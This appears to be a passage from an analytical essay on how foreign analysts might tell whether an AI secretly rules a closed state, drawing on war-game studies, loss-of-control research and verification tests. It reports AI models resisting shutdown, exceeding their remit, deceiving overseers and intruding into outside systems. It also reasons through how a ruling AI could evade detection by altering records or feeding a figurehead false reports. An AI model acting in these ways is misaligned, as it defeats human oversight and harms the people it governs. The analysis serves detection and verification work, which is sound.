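She could also decide in advance how many crises to watch. If she accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the number n that she needs to tell a rate p from a rate q is roughly:

n = 1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

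The table applies this formula to the invented rates and to some from the experiments. The last row uses an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable for very small samples.

| What she has to tell apart | Rates | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and the ruler in the example | 60% and 40% | About 65 |
| The same two, if officials reverse a quarter of all orders | 55% and 45% | About 270 |
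| Nuclear choices by GLM and ERNIE | 23% and 8% | About 60 |
| Cooperation after exploitation by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | 63% and 47% | About 100 |
| Cooperation after exploitation by Anthropic's and Google's models | 63% and 9% | 8 |

Each of the eight decisions has to follow an occasion when the state cooperated and its opponent took advantage, which may not happen often.

The example also assumes that the analyst knows both rates. Suppose instead that she has seen the ruler handle only ten earlier crises, of which he escalated four. His true rate might be 50%. If she thought every rate equally likely before she saw his record, the likelihood ratio from the seven later escalations falls from 5.1 to about 2.7. She knows even less about the AI, since nobody has watched one run a state. If she treats every rate as equally likely for the AI too, the ratio is about 1.2, which raises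 a starting probability of 1.5% to only 1.7%.

Counting escalations also ignores their order. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 19,200 pairings of small models in repeated games, points out that a steady average can hide agents that each switch back and forth every round. A state that strictly alternated between attacking and backing down would have an unremarkable escalation rate of 50%, but the alternation would look odd after ten crises. The analyst would have to specify such a pattern in advance, because anyone who searches ten events for a pattern will probably find one.

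### From games to a real state

The most obvious obstacle is that there are too few crises. If the state had two serious crises a year, observing 65 would take more than 30 years. The historical record can't supply the missing cases for the gravest choices because, as Payne notes, no state has used nuclear weapons in a great-power crisis in the 80 years since they appeared. Replies to diplomatic notes and rulings on trade permits are far more plentiful, but they are also the decisions that a ruler in full command would be most likely to leave to software.

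Escalation rates also can't be compared directly across crises. Seven of Jensen's eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. A rate measured while a model plays France may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run another country. A rise in the state's own rate might only mean that its neighbours had become more threatening.

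Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a difference in its title. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that refused in a laboratory might comply after a regime's technicians had retrained it.

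An outsider sees what the state did, which may not be what the decision-maker ordered, because generals stall and frontier commanders exceed their instructions. If they reversed a quarter of all orders at random, the analyst would need about four times as many crises, as the table shows. Payne built a similar problem into his games by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because its choice had been replaced. Anyone who saw only the outcomes would have wrongly concluded that it had chosen total war.

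An AI might also have learned from the ruler's own decisions, especially if it was an assistant in his office, since a useful assistant should anticipate what he wants. If it copied him perfectly, an analyst couldn't tell its decisions from his. Lamparth and colleagues warn that further training shifts a model's preferences without guaranteeing its behaviour, so the copy would probably be imperfect. But its errors might show only in situations the ruler had never faced, where the analyst wouldn't know what he would have done either.

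Even if the analyst could show that the ruler's habits had changed, she would still have to rule out that another human had taken over. If the ruler's brother escalates 60% of crises, as the AI does, seven escalations out of ten are equally likely under either. People also vary considerably, as Lamparth's experts did. Of the human teams that began aggressively, 94% were aggressive in the second move, compared with 65% of those that began by calming things down. That 29-point gap is larger than the 21-point gap between the second group and the GPT-4o teams that also began calmly, 86% of which turned aggressive. These are small samples from one game, but they suggest that telling aggressive people from conciliatory ones is at least as easy as telling people from machines.

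Matching a state's conduct to one particular model would be more impressive, but it would show only that the model shaped the state's decisions, not that it controlled the state. A ruler who accepted every recommendation from an AI adviser would produce the same match, even if he could overrule the adviser at any time. So would the AI's operators, if they let it choose the tactics. Reliance on AI advice may become common. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

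A single unusual act might be more informative than an average over many decisions. In Payne's games, the models made roughly 650 choices and never picked any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. If that held for real states, and if a human ruler conceded something in 5% of his decisions, one open concession would favour human rule over AI rule by at least ten to one. It probably wouldn't hold, because the result comes from three models in games with a winner, and Elbaum and Panter's short prompt made their model choose peaceful actions more often.

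### Speed, consistency and fatigue

How quickly a government replies is at most weak evidence of whether an AI controls it. People who imagine a machine government usually expect it to be fast, consistent and tireless. The expectation of speed has some basis, since Rivera and colleagues list faster decisions among the usual arguments for military AI. But an AI that can answer in a minute can also wait two days, so a slow reply is almost no evidence of a human. A very fast reply is some evidence against a human who reads every proposal himself, but the ruler might have agreed on his answer beforehand or let software reply within limits he set.

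Consistency is a worse sign, because current models aren't especially consistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A stubborn dictator might well be more consistent. Consistency also depends partly on the model's settings. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, lowering the temperature narrowed the range of escalation scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. An AI's operators could therefore make it look steady or erratic, as could the AI itself if it controlled its settings.

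An absence of fatigue would be stronger evidence of AI involvement in one ruler's decisions than in a government's. A ruler who personally negotiated for 40 hours without a lapse would be remarkable, but a foreign ministry that did so might have worked in shifts. An AI that knew foreigners were looking for signs of tiredness could also make its late-night decisions slightly worse.

These signs might still help detect an AI that had no reason to hide. A system carrying out a dead ruler's standing orders might reply immediately at any hour because it had never been instructed to delay, although a living ruler's automated office might do the same.

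## Computing, spending, appointments and other traces of who runs the state

An AI might imitate a ruler's writing and even his choices, but running a state also takes computers, electricity, money and people. Foreign analysts can sometimes observe these even when they don't know how decisions are made.

The fullest list of such traces comes from research on AI systems in general rather than on states. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders could use public information to detect an AI that had escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists from fields including cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety, and listed 12 traces. They call their methods exploratory. They had twelve weeks for the project, and there was no confirmed case to test the list on.

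### A system that outgrows its job

Bollinger and colleagues describe two ways of losing control of an AI. A "power-seeking agent" escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money elsewhere. In "institutional compromise", an organisation gives an AI access to important systems, and the AI gradually exceeds its remit without breaking into anything.

In one hypothetical example of institutional compromise, a defence ministry hands its supply chain to an AI that can see stocks, place orders, book transport and allocate money. The AI pursues efficiency aggressively, starts rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of the threats, and gives explanations that satisfy anyone who asks. Within six months, the ministry can't easily overrule it without disrupting operations. The generals discover the problem in the middle of a war, when forward units run short of supplies.

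Before then, an outsider would have found little. The AI used only the access the ministry had given it, so there was no intrusion to trace, and it drifted too gradually to cause an incident that anyone would investigate. The ministry operated the system and was also its victim, but didn't know anything was wrong. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that only someone inside the institution could tell whether the system's decisions still matched what the commanders wanted. Outsiders could at best notice effects such as contracts going to fewer suppliers or budgets that no longer fit the announced strategy.

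Institutional compromise resembles the case of the ruler who keeps every formal power but gradually stops reading anything except the summary. Bollinger and colleagues argue that AI already has every capability such a compromise needs, though their evidence comes from much smaller cases. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first.

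That is about 0.4% of the conversations. The incidents show deployed systems ignoring instructions and deceiving users, but the percentage isn't an estimate of how often AI systems scheme, because people are probably more likely to share a conversation in which the AI misbehaved.

A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected people to be too lazy to check what AI agents do. An AI that relied on this inattention would not need to evade anyone, so it would leave no signs of evasion.

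The study also leaves out cases in which people deliberately direct an AI to do harm, so its list was not meant to distinguish rule by an AI from rule by the AI's operators.

### Why the experts trusted output more than timing

The study's chapter on behaviour draws on interviews with three experts, who mostly discussed cyberattacks. They considered when a system acts, how it chooses its route to a goal, and what it produces.

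All three doubted that timing would reveal an AI. One pointed out that attackers already randomise their timing because defenders look for unnatural regularity. Another expected a rogue AI to work only during office hours. The third thought an AI might not need to disguise its timing, since an agent that divided a large job into ordinary steps could naturally work at a human pace.

The experts had more faith in the system's output as evidence. A human intruder has limited time and energy, so he does the minimum needed. An AI might do far more than the task requires, for example by disguising an entire program where a person would disguise one function. It might also use the skill of a top state agency on a trivial target. The experts thought effort so out of proportion to the task or target was the most reliable sign that no human was directing the work.

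State-level hacking skill and excessive thoroughness are much weaker signs of AI involvement when the suspect is a state. Such skill is unremarkable in a state's own hackers, and ministries can be absurdly thorough without AI. Suppose a decree fixes the dimensions of grain sacks separately for each of 40 districts. An AI with no sense of proportion might have written it, but so might an overstaffed department. To judge whether the decree was excessive, an analyst would also need to know its author's instructions, which a closed autocracy doesn't publish.

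The experts rated the choice of attack route between the other two. The individual steps of an attack look much the same whether a human or an AI takes them. A rogue AI might carry out the whole attack alone, without buying stolen passwords or tools from criminals, but a state's hackers may not need to buy them either.

A security engineer interviewed for another chapter was sceptical of the whole approach. He said of years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats worked better, but there is no known case of AI rule to base one on.

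### The twelve traces in a closed state

Most of the 12 traces depend on some kind of openness. The middle columns of the table give the ratings by Bollinger and colleagues, which they describe as working assessments. The last column shows how each trace applies to a closed state that runs its own AI models in its own data centres, publishes no budget, and punishes citizens who talk to foreigners.

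| Trace | Feasibility | Value if detected | In the closed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users share | High | High | Gone |
| Excessive or disproportionate output | High | High | Visible in decrees and acts abroad, but weak evidence |
| Traffic to commercial AI providers | Medium | High | Gone, unless the state rents foreign models |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system does | Medium | High | Needs a human source |
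| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low without regulators' access | High | Visible only abroad, where it resembles state hacking |
| Procurement, budgets and official filings | High | Medium | Gone, apart from foreign sellers' records |
| Public code and accidental leaks | High | Medium | Mostly gone |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium | Only incidents with foreign victims |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium | Only for imported systems |
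| Habits in how agents set up servers and websites | Medium | Medium | Visible only on foreign networks |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | Visible mainly to foreign victims |
| Round-the-clock activity | Medium | Low | Sometimes visible, but easy to imitate |

Bollinger and colleagues prioritize shared conversations, disproportionate output and traffic to AI providers as evidence. In the closed state, shared conversations and traffic to AI providers disappear, and disproportionate output becomes much weaker evidence.

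The most serious loss is the traffic that passes through cloud providers. A few cloud companies run most of the leading models, so an agent that depends on one of these models has to send its reasoning through their computers. One interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But a system that runs entirely on its owner's hardware sends them nothing, and the study estimates that it leaves almost no external traces.

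If a closed autocracy rented a foreign model to help it govern, the provider might learn more about the state's decisions than any intelligence service. A cautious ruler, or a cautious AI running the state, would therefore avoid renting one.

Most of the remaining traces come from what the state's systems do on other countries' networks. An analyst might learn from them that an AI agent had probed a foreign bank, but she would still know very little about who sets grain prices or who could reopen the northern border.

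### Warning signs and warning levels

One way intelligence services warn of attacks is to list the signs of a threat in advance and then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts this method. The paper defines loss of control as an AI going so far outside its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the unwanted results. This is close to asking whether anybody could get an order reversed.

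They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey
- manipulating vulnerable users or the system's operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that fitted the training but is wrong in a new situation
- drifting away from its intended behaviour over time

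Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report evidence of all seven, some of it from laboratory experiments designed to provoke them. In one set of 100 trials, an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times. That is useful evidence of what a model can do, but a foreign analyst could not learn from it whether anyone in a particular regime had tried to shut one down.

Several of the indicators also assume that the AI exceeds limits set by a human authority. In a state under AI control, the AI might issue the authorisations itself. The finance ministry would then receive a properly numbered decree in the ruler's name for, say, a second data centre, and an inspector looking for unauthorised spending would find none.

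The paper's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs. At Level 1, they appear only in research. At Level 2, they appear in isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator. At Level 3, they form consistent patterns across deployments. At Level 4, incidents are widespread, with strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed and harm occurs at scale.

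This scale would work badly for one closed state, because the lower levels depend on what observers have seen. A state that disclosed nothing could stay at Level 0 until a disaster took it straight to Level 5. It might also never visibly reach Level 5, because an AI that competently carried out a dead ruler's orders might do no more harm than he did, even though nobody could change those orders any longer.

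The ratings can also be disputed when the evidence is good. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated a group of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. One occurred in cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which published a detailed report. The think tank's own analysis found that this incident combined unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Yet its scale lists two indicators in the same system under Level 3, and three in a single case under Level 4.

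The think tank may have meant that a case must satisfy several of a level's criteria, and the incidents were too few to call widespread. But if one well-documented event could plausibly belong at Level 2, 3 or 4, the level assigned to a secretive foreign government would depend mostly on the assessor's judgement.

### Estimating a hidden data centre

Computing equipment leaves physical traces even in a closed state. A large data centre needs power lines and transformers, as well as cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Satellites can often photograph these. A specialist in satellite imagery told Bollinger and colleagues that analysts could follow the construction of the largest data centres through satellite images and announcements of chip purchases.

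Thermal images can also show whether equipment is running. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, published aerial thermal images of the gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis owned by the AI company xAI. The city's mayor had said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were on, but the images showed 33 giving off heat. The group could fly over the site, which a foreign intelligence service can't normally do in a closed autocracy, and thermal images from satellites are usually much less detailed.

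Estimating the number of chips from the cooling equipment adds further errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst counts 100 cooling units on a roof and thinks each can remove 0.5 to 1 megawatt of heat. The site can then handle 50 to 100 megawatts, and it might be half full or full. The site might use 1.1 to 1.5 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers, and each chip might need 1 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment.

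The lowest estimate is 50,000 kilowatts × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2, or about 8,300 chips. The highest is 100,000 ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1, or about 91,000. No individual range is wider than a factor of two, but the final estimates differ by a factor of eleven. The site's computing power would be even more uncertain, because newer chips do much more work than old ones.

The analyst could instead count the chips that entered the country, but smuggling makes this difficult. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. China is far more open to foreign trade than the most secretive states. Even accurate import figures don't show how many chips still work or who uses them.

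A state could hide a smaller site by splitting it among existing buildings or putting it underground, though it would still have to get rid of the heat. A data centre inside a steelworks that already used a lot of power would probably be as hard to spot as the enrichment plant that North Korea put in an old workshop.

A system capable of ruling might not need a large site. According to a cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues, running a leading model takes at least eight to 16 specialised chips, and some designs need 72 or more. At the upper figure of 2 kilowatts per chip, 72 chips would use 144 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Bollinger and colleagues also estimate that a very active agent might write 5 million tokens a day, or roughly 3.7 million words, for about $75.

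Training such a model or analysing the video from every street camera would take far more computing. A large data centre therefore indicates how much a state might have automated, but a healthy ruler who is still in charge could want the same surveillance. A low estimate of the state's computing can't rule out AI control either, because the state could have imported a trained model and run it on a few racks in a basement.

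How the state rations electricity during a shortage might be more informative. If satellites showed the capital's hospitals, barracks and palaces going dark while the computing centre stayed lit, the state would be putting its computers ahead of nearly everything a ruler normally protects. This would be somewhat more likely if the AI were protecting itself. But a ruler who depended on automated police might make the same choice, and the hospitals' generators might have broken down.

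### Supporters, purges and heirs

Selectorate theory can help predict how AI control might change a state's politics. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is the people with some say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship, the coalition might be a few thousand officers and officials. A leader with a small coalition tends to keep its members loyal with private rewards such as jobs, import licences and houses.

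Supporters stay loyal partly because they are easy to replace. Suppose a ruler needs 2,000 supporters out of 100,000 eligible people. If a supporter helps a rival take power, and the rival then picks his own 2,000 at random, the defector has only a 2% chance of being chosen. The ruler can therefore pay his supporters fairly little and still keep them.

If machines take over most of the policing and the ruler needs only 200 supporters, paying them $50,000 each per year costs him $10 million instead of $100 million. A supporter who defects to a rival with the same machines also has a smaller chance of a place among that rival's supporters, 0.2% instead of 2%, so each supporter might settle for less. An AI that had its own means of force and could maintain its own equipment might not need to reward anyone.

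An outsider can't read the payroll but might see its effects. Trading partners' customs records could show fewer imported cars and watches, and satellites could show that nobody was building villas in the officers' district. If the generals kept their titles but lost these benefits and didn't rebel, something other than money would be keeping them obedient.

The theory also suggests that purges would become less common. Rulers purge officials who might replace them or help someone else do so, and an AI with automated forces would have less to fear from an ambitious general. Purges could instead become more common if officers obeyed the AI only because they thought the ruler was alive. The AI would then have a motive to remove his old friends, doctors and bodyguards, the people most likely to discover that he was dead.

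Even if purges did stop, analysts would take time to notice. Suppose the ruler used to remove an average of two senior officials a year, at random intervals. He would still go five months without a purge about 43% of the time. If an AI never purged anyone, those five months would multiply the odds of AI control by only 2.3. After two years without a purge, the factor would be about 55, provided the ruler had no reason to change his habits.

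A lack of succession planning is weaker evidence of AI control than it sounds. An AI doesn't age and needs no heir, so it might never promote one. But human dictators often avoid naming an heir too, because an heir attracts supporters and may try to take power early. The absence would become stranger as the ruler got older, because supporters who expect him to die soon have reason to find another patron who can keep rewarding them. If he were 88 and never seen in public, with no heir and no sign of rivals gathering support, an analyst should ask why his courtiers weren't preparing for his death. However, an AI that anticipated this suspicion could present a false heir, for example by having the ruler's nephew appear at parades.

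All three signs could also appear under a human ruler with automated enforcement, because he too needs fewer supporters. Suppose patronage would fall sharply in 80% of states under AI control, in 80% of states where a human ruler had automated his police, and in 10% of states where he hadn't. A sharp fall would then multiply the odds of AI control relative to an ordinary human ruler by eight, but it would not change the odds relative to a ruler who had automated his police. Analysts can observe street cameras and police drones more easily than the inner workings of the court, so they will often know that the second comparison applies.

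It may be more useful to find out where the savings go. In selectorate theory, a leader can spend any money he doesn't need for his coalition however he likes. A human ruler who saved $90 million a year on generals might build himself a palace, promote his cousins or pay for a monument. An AI following standing orders would have no new wishes, so the money might pile up or keep funding projects that no longer served a purpose. An AI with its own goals might buy more computing power. Such spending wouldn't be decisive evidence, since some dictators live modestly and many are fascinated by technology, but it could help distinguish a human ruler from an AI that needs equally few supporters.

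The technicians' pay and housing might help with the harder problem of telling whether the AI or its operators rule. If the operators ruled, they would presumably reward themselves and whoever protected them, and new houses might appear near the computing centre. If an AI ruled and could easily replace them, their pay and housing might not improve. The difference would shrink if the AI still needed skilled people to repair its machines. Perhaps only a few hundred people in the country could do that work, and under selectorate theory rulers must pay more to supporters who are hard to replace.

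### What the victim of an AI intrusion could see

An intrusion in July 2026 showed how much an outside investigator can learn from good technical evidence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its records contained more than 17,000 events. The company used an AI model to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days.

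Hugging Face correctly concluded from these records that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. It could also tell which internal data and credentials the intruder had reached. But it did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this the victim's view.

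Hugging Face described the intrusion as a new kind of attack, but its records alone did not show whether a criminal, a government or nobody had ordered it. On 21 July, a joint disclosure with OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The missing explanation came from OpenAI, the models' operator, which said that a model had been fixated on solving an internal test.

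Operators may also be slow to find out what their own systems have done. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, the earliest dating from April.

If an AI agent from a closed autocracy broke into a foreign bank, the bank might recognise that the intruder was an AI, as Hugging Face did, and investigators might trace the attack to the state's networks. But they would need records from the state's computing centre to find out whether the ruler, the operators or the AI had chosen the target. A closed government would be very unlikely to hand these over, and an AI in control of the centre could alter them first.

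## Crisis exercises and direct tests of human command

If an unidentified AI attacked a country's banks or power stations, the government might have to respond before anyone knew who had sent the AI. RAND, an American research organisation, began rehearsing this kind of crisis in spring 2025 with its "Robot Insurgency" exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise.

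### An attack with no known author

The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

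Of the 50 player places across the four runs, current or former senior US officials filled seven, current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have made the right response much harder. The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks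 would push them towards more aggressive action.

Smith and colleagues present such games as a way to explore a problem before anyone knows which factors matter. The clash between responses came up with quite different groups of players, which is a reason to take it seriously. But every player advised the American president and nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise can't show how a wrongly accused state would react. It also can't show whether investigators would have identified the culprit, because the scenario told the players who it was. Girven, who also works on RAND's exercises, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, but no amount of play can measure how often real investigators get the answer right.

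In the exercise, rogue AI agents seized machines but humans still ran the governments, so it did not model an AI ruling a state. An AI that ruled a closed autocracy would have embassies and a foreign ministry, and it would answer questions in the ruler's name. The players' plan to cooperate with China against the AI would be no use if the AI was running China's government.

### Five tests a foreign government could ask for

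A government unsure who ruled a closed autocracy could ask the state to demonstrate that humans were in command. No government is known to have tried this on a state it suspected of being under AI control, so what follows is reasoning, apart from the historical precedents, which all come from disputes about humans.

| Test | What a pass counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A private meeting with the ruler | A dead or incapacitated ruler | Whether anyone obeys him |
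| An unscripted exchange on a leaders' hotline | The same, but less strongly | Whether he was really on the line, and whether anyone obeys him |
| A costly policy reversal | Standing orders that nobody can change | Who agreed to the reversal |
| Access for a trusted third state | A dead ruler, and perhaps a powerless one | Whether the third state is well informed and honest |
| A witnessed period with the AI switched off | Both kinds of AI control | Which humans command, and what happens when the AI comes back on |

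### Meeting the ruler

Before 2000 many foreigners pictured Kim Jong Il as an erratic recluse. In October that year the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, spent about 12 hours with him over two days. She later recalled that he himself answered questions about his missiles that her team had meant for his experts. This was good evidence that he was lucid and knew the programme, but weaker evidence that he controlled it, since a well-briefed figurehead might have known as much.

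Former president Bill Clinton met Kim Jong Il in August 2009, a year after Kim's stroke, to bring home two American journalists imprisoned in North Korea. Afterwards, the US national security adviser, James Jones, said that Kim still appeared to be in control of his government. Clinton's party, which included a doctor, could judge Kim's health over dinner, but Jones's conclusion about control went beyond that. Pyongyang had indicated before the visit that it would free the journalists, so Kim's pardon during the visit didn't show that he could make such a decision on his own.

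A double would struggle to fool a visitor who knew the ruler well. It would be easier to use the real ruler on one of his better days and feed him answers through an earpiece, which an AI could do as well as any aide.

A healthy ruler might refuse to meet foreigners because they could lead an assassin to him. Khamenei has not met even his own foreign minister since the war began, so Washington would learn almost nothing if he refused to see an American envoy.

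### Who is on the other end of a hotline?

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was a teleprinter link. The sender's machine combined each character of a message with a random one from a paper tape, and the receiver used the only other copy of the tape to reverse the process. A message from anyone without the tape would have decoded to gibberish.

Encryption on the Moscow–Washington hotline showed that a message came from the right terminal, but not who had composed it. When the two governments used the line during the Six-Day War of June 1967, the Soviet side reportedly asked whether President Lyndon Johnson was standing by the machine. Encryption couldn't confirm that, and modern encryption can't either, because an AI that managed the ruler's communications would have the keys.

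A live conversation would be a better test than a written message. A foreign leader could ask the ruler about something that happened only between the two of them, such as a joke told on a walk. But interpreters take notes and hosts hide microphones, so an AI with the transcript and a good copy of the ruler's voice might answer correctly.

The two leaders could instead agree on two phrases in person, while nobody doubts who is in charge. One would mean that all is well and the other that the speaker is under duress. Neither leader should write them down. The duress phrase could expose a group of people holding the ruler captive, which few other tests would do. It would work only if the ruler had told nobody about it and both governments had prepared for a crisis years in advance.

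An unanswered call is poor evidence that a leader has lost command. North Korea stopped answering routine calls from South Korea in April 2023, when few outsiders doubted that Kim Jong Un was in command.

### The US–China channel

The players in all four RAND runs wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, and the US and Chinese governments have since agreed on something similar. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both announced in late September 2026 that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The American announcement calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

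The announcements give few details. Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that the proposed system could carry warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world. It could also let one government explain that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack. Such an explanation would be useful in the first turn of RAND's scenario, when players didn't know whether to blame China.

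The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of talks was due on 27 November. The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communications, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)).

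The announcements include no way to check who commands either state. The channel relies on each government to know what its AI systems have done and to be willing to report it. An AI that controlled one of the governments could send a false report or none. The channel also links only Washington and Beijing. They could use it to share information about a third country's ruler who had vanished, though neither has announced such a plan.

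### Asking for something that hurts

Asking the state to reverse a policy comes closer to testing real control than any conversation. For decades North Korea denied kidnapping Japanese citizens. In September 2002 Kim Jong Il admitted the kidnappings to Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, who was visiting Pyongyang. Kim apologised and blamed members of the North's special agencies. Somebody in Pyongyang could evidently overturn a long-standing position and blame the security services. Koizumi could not tell whether Kim had decided this alone or had cleared it with his generals.

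The request determines which explanations the test can tell apart. To find out whether generals rule in the ruler's name, a foreign government should ask for something that costs the generals money. To find out whether the AI or its operators rule, it might ask the ruler to put soldiers back in charge of border posts that machines now guard. The request should be one that the ruler could not have foreseen when he gave his standing orders, which might already cover an offer of grain for an open border.

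A state could fake a reversal by announcing it and doing nothing, so observers should wait until the gates open. An AI with its own goals could also make a real concession to end the suspicion. If the concession were small compared with what the AI kept, the foreign government would learn little from it.

A granted request is much more informative than a refused one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler in command would grant a costly request 20% of the time, and that a state following standing orders would appear to grant it 1% of the time. If the state grants the request, the odds of a ruler in command versus standing orders rise twentyfold. If it refuses, the odds of standing orders rise by a factor of only 1.24, because most rulers would refuse too. Kim's admission caused so much anger in Japan that it helped to wreck the improvement in relations he wanted, so a ruler who remembers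 it has good reason to refuse.

### Letting a third state look

A ruler who would refuse to meet an enemy's envoy might still meet one from a friendly country. Wang Jiarui, a senior Chinese Communist Party official, was the first foreign visitor known to have met Kim Jong Il after his stroke, in January 2009.

An ally's doctors, engineers or military advisers might stay for weeks and see whether officers act on the ruler's spoken orders, so they could learn more than a guest at one dinner. But an ally usually wants calm and may report whatever preserves it. Suppose it would vouch for the ruler 90% of the time if he was in command and 60% of the time if he wasn't. Its assurance would then multiply the odds that he commands by only 1.5. The ally might also be sincerely mistaken, since the host decides which offices its advisers can enter.

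An innocent ruler who is ill has a reason to turn away allies as well as enemies. If an ally finds out how ill he is, it may start looking for his successor.

### Switching the machines off

In the most direct test, inspectors would watch technicians cut the power to the state's AI systems for, say, three days, while the ruler governed by telephone and paper. Three days without disruption would prove little, since clerks could carry on with last week's instructions, so the inspectors should ask for a new decision. They might pick one of 20 border posts at random and ask the ruler to open it within the hour. An AI might have prepared for this by telling all 20 posts to obey the ruler until the inspectors left, but that would give him real command of the posts for those three days.

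The inspectors couldn't be sure that they had switched everything off, since a copy capable of running the government might fit in an ordinary office building. An AI might also agree to a real shutdown if it was confident that someone would turn it back on. Operators with the same confidence could pass the test by letting the ruler govern until the shutdown ended.

Many rulers who were still in command would refuse the test, because it would show foreigners where the computers were and might leave the country without air defences for three days. Others might be unable to comply. The players in RAND's exercise doubted that the United States could shut down its own vulnerable machines on a large scale, even during an attack. Such dependence isn't the same as AI control, because a ruler who can't do without the machines may still be able to make them do what he says.

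### The ruler who believes he commands

All five tests are weakest against a sincere figurehead, a healthy ruler who doesn't know that an AI controls what he reads and rewrites his instructions. Like Salazar, he would receive visitors believing that he still ruled.

He would pass the meeting, and no interrogator could detect a lie because he would believe what he was saying. He would use the phrase that means all is well. If a visitor asked him to open the border, he might agree, and the AI could open it or show him a false report that it was open. He might even order the shutdown himself and believe a false report that it had happened.

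He might be exposed by comparing what he thinks has happened with what has. A visitor could ask him which orders he gave last month, then check them against satellite images and reports from traders. Suppose a ruler in command gets 80% of such orders carried out, and the AI lets through 60% of a figurehead's. If 4 of 10 orders came to nothing, the odds that he is a figurehead would rise by a factor of about 2.8:

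L = (0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) / (0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴) ≈ 2.8

These numbers are invented, and the result wouldn't show whether the AI or disobedient generals had blocked the orders.

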